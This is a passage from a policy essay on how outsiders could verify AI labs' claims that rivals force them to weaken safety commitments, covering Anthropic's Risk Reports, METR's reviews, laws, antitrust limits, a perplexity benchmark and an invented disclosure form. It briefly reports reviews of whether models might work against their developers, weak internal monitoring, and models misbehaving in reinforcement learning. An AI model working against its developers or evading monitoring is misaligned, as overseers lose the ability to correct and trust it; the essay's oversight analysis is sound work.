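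Even for a small lab, though, that argument applies only to long delays. The lab could still publish a safety report on time, or give testers three weeks instead of one. Leading labs also use the argument. Anthropic was among the leaders when it gave up its promise to pause, and neither OpenAI nor Google was struggling in 2025.

Some restraint may even bring in money at first. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on improving capabilities from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. It could sell more of its current models, but its next ones would take longer. This would suit a company with popular products much better than one trying to catch up, and it wouldn't suit any company for long unless rivals did the same.

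None of these cases involved a delay of years, which Karnofsky thought protection against state-backed hackers might require. They show that a strong lab can delay a release by weeks, and sometimes forgo a launch entirely. Anthropic's next decision is due in January. If a rival releases a better model before then and the security work is unfinished, a further delay would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the first six weeks of delay.

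## How outsiders could check the justification

Suppose a lab shortens its safety tests next spring and says that a rival left it no better choice. Outsiders can't judge that claim unless they can check four things:

- what rivals are doing: which model would cause the same harm, how soon, and with what protections;
- how much risk the departure adds;
- whether the lab tried less harmful alternatives, such as a shorter delay or a release to vetted customers;
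- whether the remedies it promised followed.

The evidence is split between rivals, who know most about their own plans, and the lab, whose emails and minutes record the alternatives it considered. Even the lab can only estimate the added risk, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Remedies come months later, when fewer people are paying attention.

### Anthropic's rules for marginal-risk claims

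Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and gives its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic has special rules for a report that relies on competitors. They apply if the company finds that the absolute risk from the whole industry's models is high and it goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low. The report must then also cover:

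1. how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
2. how this comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
3. the benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier;
4. what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The first two items cover rivals and added risk. The third covers the value of staying in business or pushing ahead, which is a separate question from whether to drop a particular safeguard. The fourth covers one important remedy. No item covers alternatives, so Anthropic could complete all four analyses without mentioning that it might have waited two months.

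Normally the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, must approve it too. The trustees' approval is a real check because they have no financial stake in Anthropic and so don't profit from an early release. But the policy doesn't say who decides whether the role was major.

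Outside review is compulsory when a report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version couldn't tell whether to agree with it. The reviewers receive a nearly complete copy and have 30 days to comment in public. They also judge whether the redactions were fair. Neither they nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative or partner who works there. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

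These are good terms, but they apply only once Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. In November, the company declared the threshold met because of its overall rate of progress and the models it expected, not because of any model it had released. It could therefore argue that no existing model triggers either the compulsory review or its duties to delay. The Trust can request a review at any time, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't done so for the August report. He says that in the Trust's place he would at least request one next time.

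Outsiders may also have to wait months for the four items on competitors. If Anthropic releases a model a week after one Risk Report, the next report may be almost six months away. A significantly more capable model needs its own risk analysis on release, but the policy doesn't clearly require that analysis to include them.

About once a year, a third party also reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer could establish that the board voted, but not whether the board was worried about a real rival.

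### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's reviews of several Anthropic reports show what an outsider can and can't find out. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

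That report contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on non-public evidence, which Anthropic had summarised instead of blacking out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether omitting that evidence was appropriate. A rule about redactions therefore does not cover evidence that a company never puts in the report.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the danger that Anthropic's models might work against their developers. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic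 harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

METR's November assessment was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people into Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

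METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Using Anthropic's own index of capabilities, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold of double the earlier rate of progress, which these figures alone couldn't confirm.

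Most of the evidence that might have narrowed the range is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss and warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

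Anthropic's reason may be good, since publishing a method that speeds up research could add to the harm a company does by hastening the race. But the company would then be citing competition both to excuse a departure and to hide the evidence, and readers would have to trust METR about what they couldn't see.

The public and private versions of the August report show why that matters. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence was defensible, but it left out the doubt readers most needed to know about, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission.

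All these reviews mainly assess how dangerous Anthropic's models are. They provide little evidence about its rivals, which an evaluator inside one company can't see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the risk from AI agents they used internally. An evaluator with access to four competitors could tell the public whether one of them was right to call another careless.

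### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei proposed them in September as the first step of his plan for slowing AI development, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how models behave during and after training.

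Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms are clearly better than those of the October review, although Anthropic can still redact confidential information.

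Embedded evaluators can investigate what alternatives the lab had, which other outsiders rarely can. They could find out whether anyone at the lab proposed a shorter delay, who rejected it and why. They could also return six months later to check whether the lab had carried out the remedies it promised. Amodei's description of their role doesn't include judging whether a departure was justified, but a company could easily add that.

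An AI company can dismiss its outside evaluators, which a bank can't do to its supervisor, so evaluators may hesitate to embarrass the company. To reduce this risk, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess and don't depend on it. It names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. A company with several evaluators will find it harder to quietly drop one that causes it trouble.

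A more basic difficulty is that companies' claims are often too vague to verify. For example, nobody can verify a company's claim that others will go ahead until it names a model and a date. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes this vagueness from experience in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wants investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and notice if an evaluator is incompetent or too friendly.

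### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI.

Under the accord, each company promises to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and to give its oversight staff enough power to stop models from breaking into other systems. It also promises to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether its controls work, and to set up a board committee that reads the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise".

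Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as a formal version of industry self-regulation, though the text leaves room for later laws.

Outside auditing is the part of the agreement that is useful for checking a departure. All the companies that signed have now accepted in principle that outsiders should examine their controls, so a lab can no longer say that its rivals would never agree to that. But finding that the controls work as designed doesn't show whether the company was right to redesign them. The auditors also report to boards, and the public may see none of their findings.

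In August, the leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework under which the US government can review frontier models, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the rules are secret. A private review can help officials compare several labs, but it doesn't let anyone else check a lab's claim about its competitors.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

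Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

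| Law or code | If the company changes its framework | If the company doesn't follow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | It publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation and more for later ones; a new state office oversees developers |
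| Illinois, SB 315 | Broadly similar duties to publish | Independent auditors check large developers every year from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | It records how and why in a changelog and gives the EU's AI Office the full text within five working days | It draws up a plan to put things right; under the AI Act, fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

California's requirement that a lab justify a change comes closest to what outsiders need, but the lab has 30 days after the change to do so. It could weaken a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. The law also doesn't list what a justification must contain, so "competitive conditions have changed" might be enough.

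The law also has no exception for competition, but each developer writes its own framework and can include a competitor clause. Anthropic and OpenAI both meet their legal duties through documents separate from their better-known voluntary policies, so either could depart from its voluntary policy without breaking the legal one. California does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a company makes them. That rule might well apply if a lab invented a careless rival to justify a release.

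The penalties differ greatly. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company California covers. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of up to €600 million.

OpenAI promises in its legal framework to publish its justification for any material update within 30 days, and to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable. That record must include foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the reasoning. If these conditions were public, outsiders could check a departure by watching for them. For example, a lab that justified its departure by a rival's weak safeguards would have to say that its case fails if the rival improves them.

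From 2028, Illinois's auditors could check whether a company did what its framework required. None of these four laws requires an auditor to estimate the substitution rate, or a company to show that it considered a less harmful option.

### Promises to investors

Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, its safety statements have also been statements to investors. American securities law forbids a company to mislead investors about anything a reasonable investor would consider important. Normally, an investor who sues has to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. But a company can be liable for an important falsehood in its prospectus even if it made an honest mistake.

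Courts distinguish between specific claims and aspirations. In 2017, a federal appeals court threw out a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code. The judges considered such a code "inherently aspirational", so publishing it did not amount to claiming that everyone obeyed it. Shareholders of Massey Energy also sued, after an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010. Massey had made repeated claims about its safety record, including injury figures, and a judge let the case go ahead. It settled for $265 million.

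On this reasoning, a lab that tells investors "safety is our priority" risks little. If it says that outsiders test every model for eight weeks when it knows they had only three, it could be in serious trouble. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to make vaguer promises, which would leave outsiders with less to check.

In a case against Google's parent company, the same appeals court held in 2021 that a company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. This may help explain why Anthropic's draft prospectus first warned that the company might notice an acceleration late and, a week later, said that it had done so.

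Securities law protects investors, not the people a model endangers. If a lab drops a safeguard, says so and makes more money, its shareholders have no complaint. Still, a lawsuit is one of the few ways to force a company to hand over internal documents, including those about alternatives it rejected. In securities cases, plaintiffs normally can't demand these documents until a judge has refused to dismiss the claim, which can take a year or more.

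### What rivals may tell one another

Asking rivals what they are doing would be the simplest way for a lab to find out, but antitrust law makes it risky. In the United States, competitors may not agree to restrict what they sell, and an agreement among labs to release no new models before June could look like a violation.

Good intentions are not enough to defend an agreement to limit competition. In 1978, a professional society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price argued before the Supreme Court that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because it depended on competition itself being unreasonable, which is for Congress to decide. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument, although they could try to present their agreement as a safety standard, which courts treat more leniently.

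This suspicion has some basis. In 1969, the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers had described their arrangement as cooperation on a shared problem. The case ended in a settlement that barred such agreements. AI companies could likewise agree that none of them would adopt an expensive safeguard first.

Exchanging information carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to hold back, but the risk depends on what the companies exchange. A method for detecting dangerous requests is fairly safe to share. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. Launch dates, prices and plans for computing power are much riskier to share, but a lab needs to know a rival's launch date to show that the rival is about to release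 the same thing.

Even a public offer to pause if competitors do is likely to concern a lab's lawyers, because it resembles an invitation to collude. In 2006, American regulators acted against Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts, because it had used a call with investors to tell its only real competitor on what terms it would end a price war. A lab's offer to pause would be much better for the public than Valassis's offer, but it would also tell competitors on what terms the lab would hold back.

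Cotra writes that labs learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because private sharing is so difficult socially and legally. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Until that support exists, an independent evaluator could examine two labs and publish only the relevant finding, such as that both have working safeguards against hacking. The evaluator would have to keep the labs' launch plans confidential, because competitors can break the law by passing messages through a third party.

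### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a lab could pass each one only by showing it had adequate safeguards. As The Next Web reported, they suggested perplexity, a yardstick from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives each possible next piece a probability. If the pieces that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

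perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the four pieces of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely pieces. Better models have lower perplexity.

An evaluator could run the same secret text through every lab's models and give each model a single score. Outsiders could compare the scores to check a lab's claim that a rival was close behind. The scores would not measure the rival's safeguards.

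Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the idea, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also objected that a limit on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

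His first objection seems right. Two models may predict text equally well even if only one has also been trained for months to break into computer networks, and a limit on perplexity would treat them alike.

A lab could also game the number. Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into pieces. If two models give a passage the same overall probability, e⁻⁴⁰⁰, but one splits it into 200 pieces and the other into 250, their perplexities are e² ≈ 7.4 and e^1.6 ≈ 5.0. Evaluators can correct for this by counting characters instead of pieces. It is harder to correct for a lab that submits a version of its model trained to predict ordinary text slightly worse. Turning a model into a chatbot tends to have this effect anyway, without making it less capable.

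A safety researcher might worry most about the third objection, because the limit would shift effort to reinforcement learning, the stage of training where things have been going wrong. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their reinforcement learning this year after their models misbehaved.

Publishing exact scores could also make labs less careful. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams may take fewer precautions when they know how close they are to one another. An evaluator could avoid this by announcing only whether each lab was below the limit.

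A better measure would probably combine perplexity with tests of hacking, research and other dangerous skills. It would be harder to agree on, but a lab would have to cheat on several tests at once to manipulate it.

### A disclosure form

A company could answer all four questions on one page. The form below is for an invented lab, Tarn AI, which promised eight weeks of outside testing and now wants to release a model after three. The form uses the earlier formula, in which H is the harm if only this lab acted, s is the substitution rate, E is the extra harm from speeding up the race, and B is the harm the departure prevents. Tarn measures harm in serious cyberattacks a year.

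| Item | Tarn AI's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Commitment | "Outside testers will have eight weeks with any model that can find serious software flaws on its own." |
| Departure | Breach. Three weeks of testing for Tarn-5, and for no other model. |
| Dates | Form published 1 February; release 15 February |
| Substitute | Vesper-2, free to download since 11 January. It matches Tarn-5 on nine of twelve hacking tests. Simple tricks beat its safeguards in 70 of 100 attempts. |
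| Added risk | H = 40, s = 0.8 (range 0.5 to 0.9), E = 3, B = 15. Net harm: 8 + 3 − 15 = −4 |
| Break-even | The departure does harm if s is below 0.7. |
| Alternatives | (a) Wait five more weeks: defenders get the model too late. (b) Release to vetted defenders only for five weeks: adds 2 attacks and 1 from racing, averts 12. Rejected because customers would leave. |
| Gain to Tarn | About $90 million in sales |
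| People who relied on it | 212 hospitals. Tarn has warned them and will let them cancel free of charge. |
| Remedies | Finish the tests and publish them by 22 March; pay $30 million to independent safety research by 31 March; support a named bill that requires testing |
| Outside check | The evaluator saw everything, agrees about Vesper-2, and puts s at 0.6. |
| Withheld | Details of two attack methods |
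| Prediction | No more than 20 serious attacks traced to Tarn-5 by 15 August |

The form meets the standard of proof in the coal cases, since it names the substitute and estimates how much harm it would replace. It also shows that the departure isn't justified. By Tarn's own figures, releasing the model to defenders alone would result in net harm of 2 + 1 − 12 = −9, which is better than −4. Tarn rejected that option to keep customers, and the next row gives their value. With the evaluator's estimate of s = 0.6, the departure does net harm of 16 + 3 − 15 = 4.

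A less honest lab could easily have hidden this by changing one estimate. If Tarn had written that a release to defenders would avert four attacks instead of twelve, the result would have been −1, and the full release would have looked better. Nobody outside the lab could have proved the figure wrong on 1 February. The evaluator should therefore make its own estimates before seeing the lab's, and the form should show both.

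Tarn could also select only the evidence that favors its case. Vesper-2 matches Tarn-5 on nine of twelve tests, but the other three might cover the long attacks on company networks that matter most. An evaluator should pick the tests, or at least list those on which Vesper-2 does worse.

A lab can also offer remedies that change nothing, by promising only what it was going to do anyway, such as finishing its tests, or by supporting a bill that has no chance of passing. Payment is easier to check, but the lab can still profit from breaking its commitment. Tarn pays $30 million and gains $90 million, so it comes out $60 million ahead, and a lab that did this often would be buying its way out of its promises.

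The prediction has a similar weakness. Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, so Tarn's count could stay under 20 because nobody traced the other attacks. It would be better to have the evaluator decide in August how to count untraced attacks, and to publish each lab's record of past predictions beside its next form.

A lab can avoid the form most easily by not filing it. It can call a departure a clarification, or say that it is still "evaluating the implications". If it breaches the commitment in secret, outsiders depend on embedded evaluators or employees to report it. A law could help by requiring labs to file the form before a departure takes effect. California now accepts an explanation up to 30 days afterward.

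Two labs could also cite each other to justify weakening their safeguards. Tarn might cite a rival's weakly protected model in February, and the rival might cite Tarn-5 in April to justify weakening the safeguards on its next model. Both forms might be accurate, but a public register listing every form by date, with the substitute named in each, would show that the two labs were lowering their safeguards in turn.
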